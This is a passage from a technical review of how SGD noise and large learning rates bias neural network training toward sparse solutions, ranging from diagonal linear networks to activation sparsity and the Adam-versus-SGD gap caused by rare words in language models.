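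The exponential comes from the same arithmetic as the 10% rises and falls. A single SGD step multiplies $w_{+,i}$ by $1 - z$ and $w_{-,i}$ by $1 + z$, where $z$ is the learning rate times the example's error times its value of feature $i$. In gradient flow, one weight grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so the product $w_{+,i}\, w_{-,i}$ stays at $\alpha^2$. A finite step multiplies the product by $1 - z^2$, which is less than 1 for small non-zero $z$. The average of $z^2$ is about $4\eta^2 s_i L$, and compounding these reductions over all steps gives a final product of $\alpha_{\infty,i}^2$. Gradient flow could have reached the same final state only from smaller initial weights.

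This also explains why slower convergence gives a stronger bias. While the loss is high, noise at every step keeps shrinking the product, and a run that fits the data quickly leaves less time for this. Pesme and colleagues showed that for small $\alpha$ the integral is of order $S \ln(S/\alpha^2)$, where $S$ is the smallest sum of absolute values among the exact fits. With $S = 5$ and constants ignored, that is about 31 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 54 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Noise therefore shrinks a small initialization by a larger factor than a moderate one. For very large $\alpha$, they expect noise to make no difference because the loss falls too quickly. They observed this in simulations but did not prove it.

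Adding label noise of strength $\delta_t$ replaces $L$ with $L + \delta_t^2$ inside the integral, which strengthens the bias. The noise must fade during training, or it can keep the weights from converging.

The theorem covers only small learning rates. Its upper limit on the rate includes a factor of 1/400, and at that limit the effective scale is less than 0.1% below $\alpha$ if the integral of the loss is the same as under noise-free gradient flow. A reduction as large as that from 0.1 to 0.0135 therefore needs rates well above those the proof covers. In their experiments, Pesme and colleagues used the largest rate at which training still converged.

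They tested the prediction on regression problems with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero true coefficients, with Gaussian inputs and no noise in the targets. SGD and full-batch gradient descent used the same learning rate. SGD reached a lower validation loss at every initialization scale they tried, and they estimated a more than tenfold difference in the sparsifying effect. In a more direct test, they started SGD at a scale of 0.01, used its recorded losses to compute a smaller effective initialization scale for each coefficient, and ran full-batch gradient descent from those scales. It converged to nearly the same solution as SGD in about the same number of steps, but each step used all 40 examples instead of one.

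Continuous-time models of SGD are usually accurate only in the limit of tiny learning rates. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar stochastic equation tracks SGD at a fixed, possibly large learning rate when the number of coefficients is large. They assumed a new Gaussian example at every step. With unlimited fresh data, only the true coefficients fit, so their theorem does not show which exact fit SGD reaches when a small training set allows many.

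### Large learning rates without noise

A large learning rate can change the solution even when each step uses the whole training set. Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*, showed this for diagonal networks trained on uncentered data, meaning that the features' averages are not zero. Large steps can move such a network into the sparsity-inducing regime from starting weights at which gradient flow would have stayed in the kernel regime.

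The proof uses the fact that gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the largest curvature of the loss there is at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last one. Nacson and colleagues proved that in a diagonal network this limit also bounds a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

With one training example whose inputs are all 1, and half the squared error as the loss, the largest curvature at an exact fit is $4\sum_i (w_{+,i}^2 + w_{-,i}^2)$, which is at least four times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only where that sum is at most 5, which excludes fits in which large positive and negative coefficients cancel. Centering the data matters because, if the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, each coefficient has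 its own curvature and the limit applies to the largest coefficient instead of the sum. Even when the limit applies to the sum, it does not single out the sparsest solution, since $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0)$ have the same sum.

### Why large steps help SGD and can hurt full-batch descent

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) dropped the continuous-time approximation and analyzed the actual steps, for any batch size. If training converges to an exact fit, that fit approximately minimizes $Q$ with the effective scale

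$$\alpha_{\infty,i}^2 = \alpha^2 \prod_k \left|1 - z_{k,i}^2\right|$$

where $z_{k,i}$ is the learning rate times the minibatch gradient for coefficient $i$ at step $k$. The result holds for any sequence of learning rates, provided that all coefficients share the same rate at each step, which rules out Adam. The paper also proved that training converges when the learning rate is below a constant divided by the curvature of the data and the size of the solution.

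For small learning rates, the effective scale stays close to $\alpha$. With Gaussian inputs and learning rates within the range of the paper's convergence proof, the total shrinkage grows in proportion to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so halving the batch size has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The shrinkage becomes very large near the learning rate at which training diverges, even with the full batch. The paper's central experiment had 20 examples, 30 features, 3 non-zero coefficients and a starting scale of 0.1. As the learning rate rose, the test error of SGD fell and that of full-batch gradient descent rose, although the effective scale shrank for both, so the total shrinkage alone cannot explain the difference.

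This happens because the shrinkage is distributed differently over the coefficients. When the initialization is small, training approximately minimizes a weighted sum of absolute values, with penalty weight $\ln(1/\alpha_{\infty,i})$ on $|\beta_i|$. If the effective scale $\alpha_{\infty,i}$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 for every coefficient, all the penalty weights double and their proportions stay the same. If it shrinks only for the relevant coefficients, their penalty weights become twice those of the irrelevant ones, which biases training against using them.

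Full-batch gradient descent mainly shrinks the relevant ones. With independent Gaussian inputs, the full-batch gradient at the start is roughly minus the true coefficient vector, so it is large for the relevant coefficients and close to zero for the others. The gradient on a single example is spread much more evenly, because it is the example's error times its inputs, and irrelevant inputs are as large as relevant ones. For example, if three true coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero, the squared full-batch gradient is about 1 for the relevant coefficients and 0 for the others, while the squared single-example gradient averages 5 for the relevant coefficients and 3 for the others.

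The more concentrated gradient leads to the less sparse solution here, even though it is concentrated on exactly the right coefficients. In gradient flow from small weights, the same concentration helps because the relevant weights grow first. At large learning rates, it also reduces the effective scale of those weights the most.

The paper proved the formula for the effective scale, but the full explanation also relies on Gaussian data without noise in the targets and on an observation from simulations that the first few steps largely determine how the shrinkage is distributed. SGD and full-batch descent differ most just below the learning rate at which training diverges. Near that rate, the relevant coefficients in full-batch descent oscillate, and each oscillation shrinks their effective scale further, while in SGD all the coefficients fluctuate about equally.

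### A correction to the effective scale

The theorem also contains a small shift in the starting point, which the 2023 paper showed to be negligible at moderate learning rates. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, found that at large ones it can partly cancel the harm to full-batch descent. They named the shift "Drift" and the shrinkage of the effective scale "Gain". One step adds $-\ln|1 - z^2|$ to the Gain and

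$$\ln\left|\frac{1+z}{1-z}\right| - 2z$$

to the Drift. At $z = 0.1$ these are 0.010 and 0.0007, so the Drift hardly matters. At $z = 0.9$ they are 1.66 and 1.14. The Gain grows whatever the sign of $z$ (as long as $|z|$ is below 1.41), but the Drift takes the sign of $z$. It therefore builds up early in training, when gradients keep their sign, and cancels when the weights swing back and forth.

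Their worked example has two training inputs, $(1.41, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1.41, 1)$, both with target 3.1. The sparse solution is $(0, 0, 3.1)$, the dense one is $(2.19, 2.19, 0)$, and every exact fit lies on the line through them. The sparse solution has the smaller sum of absolute values but the larger curvature, at least 6.2 compared with 4.4. With a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent can settle where the curvature is at most 6.7, and Sanyal and colleagues found that it ended close to the sparse solution. A rate of 0.4 lowers the limit to 5, which excludes the sparse solution. Training then oscillated and ended with more weight on the first two coefficients. Depending on the data, a curvature limit can therefore exclude sparse solutions as well as dense ones.

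Sanyal and colleagues then changed the update so that coefficients with large gradients lose the least effective scale. They tested it on a problem with 48 examples, 768 features and 4 non-zero coefficients, using a learning rate of 0.35 for the first 500 passes. The modified method recovered the true coefficients much better than gradient descent. It also did better than SGD with batches of 12, which failed to recover them accurately, so large learning rates do not guarantee that SGD finds the sparse solution, even in this model. The proof that the modified method converges applies only to much smaller learning rates.

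### Networks without built-in coordinates

All these theorems concern networks in which each input has its own weights. This is a strong assumption because it ties the noise to the coordinates, so a weight near zero stops only its own input from receiving noise. In an ordinary layer, every hidden unit mixes all the inputs.

Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, showed that the bias changes when the diagonal structure goes. They first analyzed standard linear networks, which have full weight matrices and no activation functions. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, the resulting coefficient vector $\theta$ minimizes

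$$V(\theta) = \frac{D}{D+1}\, \lVert\theta\rVert^{\frac{D+1}{D}} - \frac{\theta \cdot \theta(0)}{\lVert\theta(0)\rVert^{\frac{D-1}{D}}}$$

among all exact fits, where $D$ is the number of layers and $\theta(0)$ is the coefficient vector at the start. With tiny starting weights the last term vanishes, so training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm at any depth, not only with two layers. Nothing in $V$ refers to the coordinate axes. If one rotates the inputs and the starting point together, the solution rotates with them, so the network has no reason to prefer solutions with many zero coefficients.

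Lyu and Zhu studied SGD on rank-1 networks, in which each weight matrix except the last layer's vector is the product of one column and one row. Gradient descent keeps this form, so a rank-1 network behaves as a standard network with a special initialization. A diagonal network is a poorer stand-in for a standard network, because gradient descent does not keep a standard network's weight matrices diagonal even if they start that way. In a continuous-time model of SGD like the one Pesme and colleagues used, the sampling noise adds a term to $V$ that offsets part of the influence of the starting weights, which moves the solution toward the smallest Euclidean norm rather than the smallest sum of absolute values.

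The theorems assume a squared loss, an exact fit and balanced layers, meaning adjacent layers start with matching sizes and directions. The size of the noise term depends on the whole random path of training. Lyu and Zhu could not evaluate it exactly, so their claim that the noise term offsets the starting weights rests on a qualitative argument and simulations.

The simulations used three-layer rank-1 networks and four-layer standard linear networks, trained on 40 examples with 100 features, 20 of which mattered. With batches of 4, SGD ended closer to the minimum-norm solution than full-batch gradient descent did, and this held under small departures from balance. SGD also ended closer to the true coefficients, so a better result from SGD is not evidence that it found a sparser solution.

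In both diagonal and rank-1 networks, noise makes the solution depend less on the starting weights. In networks with full weight matrices, noise can also lower the rank, the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024) found that in two-layer linear networks with a squared loss, gradient descent keeps the initial rank, while SGD with label noise reduces it whatever the initialization. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a related result by Wang and Jacot for deep linear networks, in which SGD can move to a lower rank but cannot return to a higher one, while noise of equal size in every direction can raise the rank again. This resembles the way label noise traps a weight near zero, except that the matrix loses a direction instead of a single weight. But a rank-one weight matrix,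 like a rank-one gradient, can be nonzero in every entry, so a mask that froze most of its weights would not capture this kind of simplicity.

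## 2022 to 2026: tests in nonlinear networks

Noise and large learning rates can favor sparse solutions in diagonal networks, but it is not obvious what they would make sparse in an ordinary network. Researchers trained nonlinear networks to find out, and reported sparse activations, redundant neurons and vanishing first-layer weights. It is harder to show that SGD's noise caused these effects, because practical training often also involves weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights toward zero), normalization layers and activation functions that output zero by design.

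### A training loss that levels off

Image classifiers are often trained with a high learning rate that drops late in the run. While the rate is high, the training loss levels off well above zero, and it falls again only when the rate drops. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that a longer plateau led to better accuracy on new images.

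The plateau arises because the weights keep jumping across a valley in the loss. A simple example is a model with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{4}(1 - \theta^2)^2$, which is zero at $\theta = 1$. The curvature there is 2, so gradient descent can settle there only at learning rates below 1. At a rate of 1.1, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss between 0.028 and 0.015. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that SGD behaves similarly on a version of this model with random inputs, provided the inputs vary little in size.

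They proposed that a slower movement continues beneath the jumping. Drawing one example at random gives the same step as using the whole training set with random errors added to the targets. As in diagonal networks, this noise normally fades as the loss falls. On a plateau at loss level $\delta$ it keeps its strength, as label noise does. Their model of the slow movement is

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\, dt + \sqrt{\eta\,\delta}\; \Phi^\top dB_t$$

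where $\Phi$ has one row for each training example and one column for each parameter, and its entries are the derivatives of the predictions. The random push on a parameter is therefore proportional to the length of its column, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on it.

In a ReLU network, the column of $\Phi$ for a weight leading into a neuron has a zero for every example on which the neuron is inactive. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that the noise shrinks any column not needed to fit the data, so that each neuron becomes active on as few examples as possible. This would make the activations sparse, but not the weights. In a small test with 12 training points and 100 neurons, the rank of $\Phi$ fell because activations became zero, while the weights did not.

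In larger networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the share of a layer's activations that are non-zero, averaged over the training set. They counted neurons as one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95, so a low value can reflect duplicate neurons as well as zeros. They trained DenseNet-100, an image classifier, on three sets of small photographs with batches of 256 and no weight decay. Near the output, the measure was typically 50% to 60% with small learning rates and 10% to 20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, test error was about 60% with a small rate and 35% with a large one. They left open whether the sparser activations caused the better accuracy.

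These runs leave out weight decay, which removes one alternative explanation, but they compare small learning rates with large ones, not SGD with full-batch descent. The standard DenseNet design also includes batch normalization, which centers and rescales each layer's signals.

They tested full-batch gradient descent with large steps only on a diagonal network, with 80 examples, 200 features and 20 non-zero true coefficients. Its loss also leveled off, but the solution was much less sparse than SGD's and the test loss did not improve. For small ReLU networks, they simulated the equation above in steps a tenth the size of SGD's. The activations became sparser, as they did with SGD, only when the simulation included the noise term. This is good evidence that noise matters in those networks, although they tuned the noise strength in each case to match the SGD run.

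### Neurons that SGD cannot revive

Noise could also remove a whole neuron. Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, as is its bias (the constant added to its input), and its activation function outputs zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and GELU do. The outgoing weights have zero gradient because the neuron's output is zero. The gradients of the incoming weights and bias are also zero because they are proportional to the outgoing weights, so no minibatch can change the neuron's weights or bias.

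Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, define an "invariant set" as a region of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once inside. The parameter settings at which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights form one such set, because the two neurons always receive identical gradients and so stay identical. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets in which one neuron's weights are all zero and 4,950 in which two neurons have identical weights.

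SGD can be drawn toward an invariant set because the noise pointing away from it fades to nothing there. For a single parameter $\theta$ with an invariant set at zero, the noise near zero is proportional to $\theta$, so equal percentage rises and falls pull the parameter down, as they do in a diagonal network. If $D(\theta)$ is half the variance of a single example's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size, then near zero

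$$d\theta \approx -L''(0)\,\theta\, dt + \sqrt{D''(0)}\;\theta\, dB_t$$

The logarithm of $\theta$ then drifts at an average rate of $-L''(0) - \frac{1}{2}D''(0)$. Zero is therefore attracting if

$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} D''(0) > 0$$

and not attracting if the sum is negative.

Noise can satisfy this condition even where the loss has a local maximum. The loss $\frac{1}{4}(\theta^2 - 1.5)^2$ has minima at about $\pm 1.22$ and a local maximum at zero, where $L''(0) = -1.5$. If the noise is $\zeta\theta$, then $D''(0) = \zeta^2$ and the parameter collapses to zero once $\zeta$ exceeds about 1.73. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, trajectories with $\zeta = 0.1$ stayed around the minima, and those with $\zeta = 2.5$ went to zero, where the loss is 0.56. With enough noise, SGD can settle on a simpler model that fits the data worse.

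They then looked for collapse in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU in place of ReLU. They removed neurons whose weights were below 10% of the layer's maximum norm, grouped near-identical ones, and counted the independent neurons that remained. Several layers contained large clusters of almost identical neurons. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. So did training longer at the initial rate of 0.1, which also raised accuracy after the rate dropped to 0.01. These layers are sparse in the sense that they have few distinct neurons, though every weight can still be large.

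All these runs used momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, which makes the cause uncertain. Weight decay pulls neurons toward zero and toward each other, because it shrinks the difference between any two neurons in the same proportion as the neurons themselves. In the one-parameter condition, it adds its coefficient to $L''(0)$. Its effect over a fixed number of steps grows with the learning rate. Ignoring momentum, which speeds up the decay, 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 shrink a weight that receives no gradient to 0.7% of its starting size, while at a rate of 0.01 the weight keeps 61%. Weight decay alone should therefore cause more collapse at higher learning rates.

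Chen and colleagues also varied the noise directly by giving a share of the examples in each batch random labels. With the learning rate and weight decay fixed, networks trained with more random labels had fewer independent neurons. This supports their account, although random labels also weaken the average gradient that opposes weight decay. Under their account, batch size should also affect the number of independent neurons, because the noise term depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, but the number did not change with batch size in any simple way. They suggest that sampling without replacement and random changes to the images may be responsible.

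The two causes are hard to tell apart even in theory. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, in a linear network trained to imitate another, noise changes the average strength of each learned direction exactly as an explicit squared-weight penalty would. They also cite work by Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch training with an explicit penalty on the gradient's size performed as well as SGD, but that result does not show whether the two methods produce equally sparse networks.

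### First-layer weights on irrelevant inputs

Some inputs have no bearing on the target, and a network can ignore them at any layer. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, found that minibatch SGD tends to do so in the first layer, by shrinking the weights attached to those inputs to zero. They first proved a result for linear networks with a squared loss and irrelevant inputs that are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. On average, one step multiplies such a weight by

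$$1 - \eta\, a\, s_j \ \text{ (full batch)} \qquad\qquad 1 - \eta\, a\, s_j - \frac{\eta^2 a^2 c^2}{2b} \ \text{ (SGD)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the mean square of the input, $b$ is the batch size, $c$ depends on how much the squared inputs vary, and $a$ measures how strongly the later layers use the neuron.

The extra term comes from the variation between batches. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, both targets are 0, and the learning rate is set so that a step on input $x$ multiplies the weight by $1 - 0.05x^2$. Two full-batch steps use the average $x^2$, which is 5, so they multiply the weight by $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. Two SGD steps, one on each example, multiply it by $0.95 \times 0.55 = 0.5225$.

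Under full-batch descent, the later layers often stop using a neuron before its first-layer weights have shrunk to zero. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so they stay where they are without affecting the predictions. SGD can keep shrinking them if something, such as noisy targets, prevents it from coming to rest. Consider the model $abx$ with two training examples, both with input 1 and with targets 1 and −1. Full-batch descent stops at any point where $ab = 0$, such as $a = 1$, $b = 0$. From that point, SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to $b = 0.1$ and then to $b = -0.01$ and $a = 0.989$, and repeated passes shrink $a$ further. For a two-layer diagonal network, the time needed is provably proportional to $B/\eta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore quadruples the time, and doubling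 the batch size doubles it.

The main experiments used 5,000 random inputs with 15 coordinates, of which 5 determined the target. Each input appeared twice, once with a small random error added to its target and once with the same error subtracted, which keeps SGD oscillating. Full-batch gradient descent and SGD reached similar losses from the same starting weights. The norm of the irrelevant first-layer weights stopped falling under full-batch descent but kept falling toward zero under SGD, at a speed proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This pattern did not appear in later layers. Smaller batches also gave cleaner first layers in ReLU networks and in a classifier for handwritten digits.

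Full-batch descent with weight decay produced the same clean first layer, so SGD's noise is not the only way to get it. Weight decay is also more dependable. Noise cannot move the weights attached to pixels that are blank in every digit image, so these weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay removes them. In ReLU networks without weight decay, irrelevant weights can even grow, because each neuron is active on only part of the data, and an input that is irrelevant overall may be correlated with the remaining error on that part.

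### Activations that are almost all zero

Large ReLU networks develop sparse activations without being explicitly trained to. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured the share of non-zero activations in the feed-forward layers of T5, a language model, and the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier. The share starts at about 50%, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs to the ReLU equally often, and falls during training. They then replaced ViT's training data with noise to test whether structure in the data caused the drop.

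| Model and training data | Non-zero activations after training |
|---|---|
| T5-Base, web text | 2.7% on average, from 1.1% to 12.0% by layer |
| ViT, photographs with correct labels | 6.3% on average |
| ViT, photographs with random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| ViT, random pixels | Under 10% in every layer |
| ViT, random pixels and labels, never repeated | Nearly 10% to 20% in the middle layers |

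The last row also rules out a full explanation from overfitting, because a network cannot memorize examples it never sees twice. Li and colleagues concluded that the cause may lie in the training process, and they derived how it could begin. Let the output be $f = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(p_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $p_j$ is the input to neuron $j$ and $v_j$ contains its outgoing weights. With a squared loss, the gradient for an active neuron is

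$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot (f - y)$$

If the outgoing weights are random and independent with mean zero, every term averages to zero except the one containing the product of $v_i$ with itself, leaving $\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i \rVert^2\, p_i$, which is positive. An untrained neuron's random contribution to the output increases the error on average, so gradient descent reduces the neuron's activation.

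The argument does not depend on minibatch noise, and full-batch gradient descent would start in the same direction. Activations can also become sparse without SGD. T5 was trained with Adafactor, an optimizer related to Adam, and SGD could not train either transformer effectively. In ResNet-50, which both Adam and SGD can train, Adam gave sparser activations in two of the three layers of each block and about the same sparsity in the third. The proof covers only the last hidden layer at the first training step, but sparsity develops over many steps.

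*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to every hidden layer and traced how the effect reinforces itself. The inputs to most layers have already passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative. A positive gradient at a neuron's input then gives a positive gradient for the weights leading into it, and descent makes those weights more negative, so more neurons fall below zero. In a five-layer network without normalization, the weights drifted this way even when inputs and targets were random numbers, except in the first layer, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function. Higher learning rates made the drift faster and larger, and momentum sped it up. The learning rate can therefore affect activation sparsity through the average gradient as well as through noise.

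The evidence on batch normalization conflicts. Shvetsov and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of the inputs to activation functions were typically negative, except in a ResNet with batch normalization. Batch normalization re-centers those inputs, which disrupts the drift. When Li and colleagues removed it from ResNet-18, however, sparsity hardly changed in most layers. To train that network at all, they had to add a scaling factor and cut the learning rate tenfold, which weakens the drift.

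The activation function has a clearer effect. BERT showed no sparsity with tanh, which maps negative inputs to negative outputs. The same drift also pushes GELU and SiLU activations toward zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* notes that this effective sparsity arises in current models without any explicit constraint, and that the field has no unified account of it.

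Shvetsov and colleagues forced different levels of activation sparsity on four small and medium-sized architectures and found that performance stayed nearly flat up to about 70% zeros, then dropped sharply. The curve they fitted to 79 measurements predicts a loss of about 0.2 percentage points at 70% and 11 at 90%, relative to the best result for each architecture. This threshold does not apply to every transformer. Li and colleagues found that T5 performed almost normally with only its 64 largest activations kept, about 2% of the 3,072 in the base model.

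Another explanation connects sparse activations to flat minima, where the loss curves little and to which SGD's noise may drive a network. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposed a version of it, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned it into an equation:

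$$\text{share of active neurons} = \frac{\text{curvature term}}{\lVert \text{layer input} \rVert^2 \times (\text{gradient at the activations})^2}$$

For a single token, the squared gradient norm of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights is the squared norm of the layer's input times the squared gradient at the neuron's output if the neuron is active, and zero otherwise. If the active neurons have gradients of similar size, dividing the sum over all neurons by this product gives approximately the number of active neurons. The sum, averaged over data, approximates the curvature of the loss once the network fits well.

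The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever makes the activations sparse. Peng and colleagues found that the denominator grew faster than the curvature term during training, so growing inputs and gradients contributed to the sparsity, and flatness alone does not explain it. They used the equation to design changes that raised activation sparsity by at least 36% during inference and 50% during training, relative to ordinary transformers, on image and text data. They say that extending the proofs from diagonal networks to general deep networks is still conjectural.

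As in Nemotron-H, the gradient of a whole minibatch would have little of this sparsity. Li and colleagues found that in the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base, 99% of neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens, and the least active neuron on about 0.001%. Their training batches had about 131,000 encoder tokens, so at those rates 99% of the neurons would be active on more than 1,300 tokens per batch, and the least active on about one.

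## 2021 to 2025: Adam, rare words and selective fine-tuning in language models

When a language model trains on a minibatch of text, some weights can get far larger gradients than others, even if nearly every neuron is active. Much of this difference comes from word frequency, which also helps explain why SGD, which trains image classifiers well, is much slower than Adam at pretraining language models.

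### Rare words in the output layer

The output layer of a language model has one row of weights, $w_k$, for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. At every position in the text, the layer multiplies each row by $x$, the output of the layers below, and converts the resulting scores into a probability $p_k$ for each token. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of row $k$ at that position is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[y = k]\right) x$$

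where $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. In an untrained model with $c$ tokens, every $p_k$ is about $1/c$. Row $k$ therefore gets a large gradient where token $k$ comes next and a tiny one everywhere else. Averaged over the text, its gradient is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, except for the very rarest tokens.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens followed it exactly, the ten most common tokens would make up about 26% of the text. Ignoring the $1/c$ term and assuming that the average $x$ has the same length for every token, their rows (0.02% of the total) would hold about 94% of the squared norm of the output layer's first gradient, even though that gradient has no exact zeros.

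Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, argued that rare words slow SGD down because together they make up much of the text, even though each one is rare. In a two-class problem with a 99:1 split, failing on the rare class affects 1% of the data, whereas under Zipf's law the tokens outside the top 100 would make up more than half of the text.

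They trained GPT2-Small, a 12-layer language model, on Wikipedia text, sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Adam lowered the loss on all ten groups. SGD lowered it on the frequent groups and made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 SGD steps, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. Loss on held-out text followed the same pattern.

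The loss on rare words can rise at first because the model learns early to give common words more probability, which leaves less for the rest. In a small linear model, plain gradient descent fitted every class eventually, but the loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value only after 1,000 steps.

### One common word and one rare word

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified loss in which each word has a single output weight. A word's loss is its frequency times half the squared distance between its weight and that weight's best value. Suppose one word comes next at 50% of positions and another at 0.1%, and both weights start at a distance of 1 from their best values.

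| | Word at 50% of positions | Word at 0.1% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient at the start | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| First SGD step, learning rate 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| First Adam step, learning rate 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance left after 100 SGD steps | 0 | 0.82 |
| Distance left after 100 steps of 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

SGD gets the common word's weight exactly right in one step, but needs about 350 steps to bring the rare word's weight halfway and 2,300 to bring it 99% of the way. A higher learning rate would speed up the rare word but make the common word's weight overshoot, and at learning rates above 4 the common word's weight diverges. The last row of the table uses sign descent, which moves every weight by the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam behaves similarly. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant does not change Adam's steps (as long as the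 gradients stay well above $\epsilon$), so the two weights follow the same path under Adam.

Small batches weaken this equalizing effect. With 100 positions per batch, the rare word is missing from about nine batches in ten. If its gradient is the same at each appearance and zero otherwise, Adam moves its weight by an average of about 0.3 times the learning rate per step, while the common word's weight moves by nearly the full learning rate. The common word's steps are then about three times as large on average, compared with 500 times under SGD. In the GPT2-Small run, each batch held about 524,000 tokens, so a word with 0.1% frequency would appear about 500 times in every batch.

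Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for an output layer in which each word has its own separate input direction. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the loss on a word falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the word's frequency and $t$ is time, so the rare word in the example needs 500 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. Kunstner and colleagues note that this setting favors sign descent because the inputs line up with the coordinate axes.

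Under SGD, the weights with the largest gradients learn fastest. This is a handicap because the other weights need to move just as far, and their gradients are small because their words are rare.

### The same slowdown in images

If word frequency causes the slowdown, other kinds of data with similar frequencies should show it too. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. They added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and placing a small barcode in one corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. Both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained only on the barcoded images, where all classes are equally common, so the barcodes were not hard to learn in themselves.

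They also trained ResNet-18 on two subsets of ImageNet with about 10,000 images each. SGD and Adam performed similarly when all classes were equally common, but SGD fell behind when class frequencies followed $1/k$. A vision transformer gave the same result, so the transformer architecture alone does not explain SGD's difficulty.

Unequal class frequencies alone do not always slow gradient descent. When the inputs were nearly at right angles, a linear model learned each example independently, and gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast. The slowdown returns when inputs point in similar directions, as the inputs to a transformer's output layer tend to.

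Another test reweighted the loss instead of changing the data. Giving rare classes more weight, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, consistently improved SGD. Weighting them by $1/\pi_k$, which fully cancels the difference in frequency, did not help on some problems, because training then minimizes a substantially different loss.

### Noise and curvature as explanations

Noise in minibatch gradients, an earlier explanation for the gap between Adam and SGD, is probably not its main cause. Language data seems to produce heavy-tailed noise, with occasional gradients far larger than usual, and in 2020 Zhang and colleagues showed that methods like Adam cope with it better than SGD. But Kunstner and colleagues found the same separation between frequent and rare words in a one-layer transformer trained with full batches, which removes minibatch noise, as well as in the barcode experiment. Noise may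 still widen the gap in ordinary training, but they did not measure how much.

Another explanation concerns curvature. SGD needs small steps where the loss curves sharply and large steps where it is flat, but it has only one learning rate. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which helps if parameters with large gradients also have high curvature. Researchers had observed this correlation in neural networks but did not know why it arose or why it would be stronger in language models.

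Word frequency can produce it. In a linear model whose weights all start at zero, every row of the output layer has the same curvature, so there is no correlation yet. Suppose training has reached the point where the model gives token $k$ a probability $p$ at the positions where it is correct and close to zero elsewhere. The gradient and curvature of row $k$ are then approximately

$$\text{gradient} \approx -(1-p)\,\pi_k\, \bar{x}_k \qquad\qquad \text{curvature} \approx p(1-p)\,\pi_k\, \bar{H}_k$$

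where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average of $x$ over those positions and $\bar{H}_k$ is the average of $x x^\top$. Both contain the factor $\pi_k$, so frequent words have both larger gradients and higher curvature. The curvature explanation and the frequency explanation are therefore compatible, at least in this layer.

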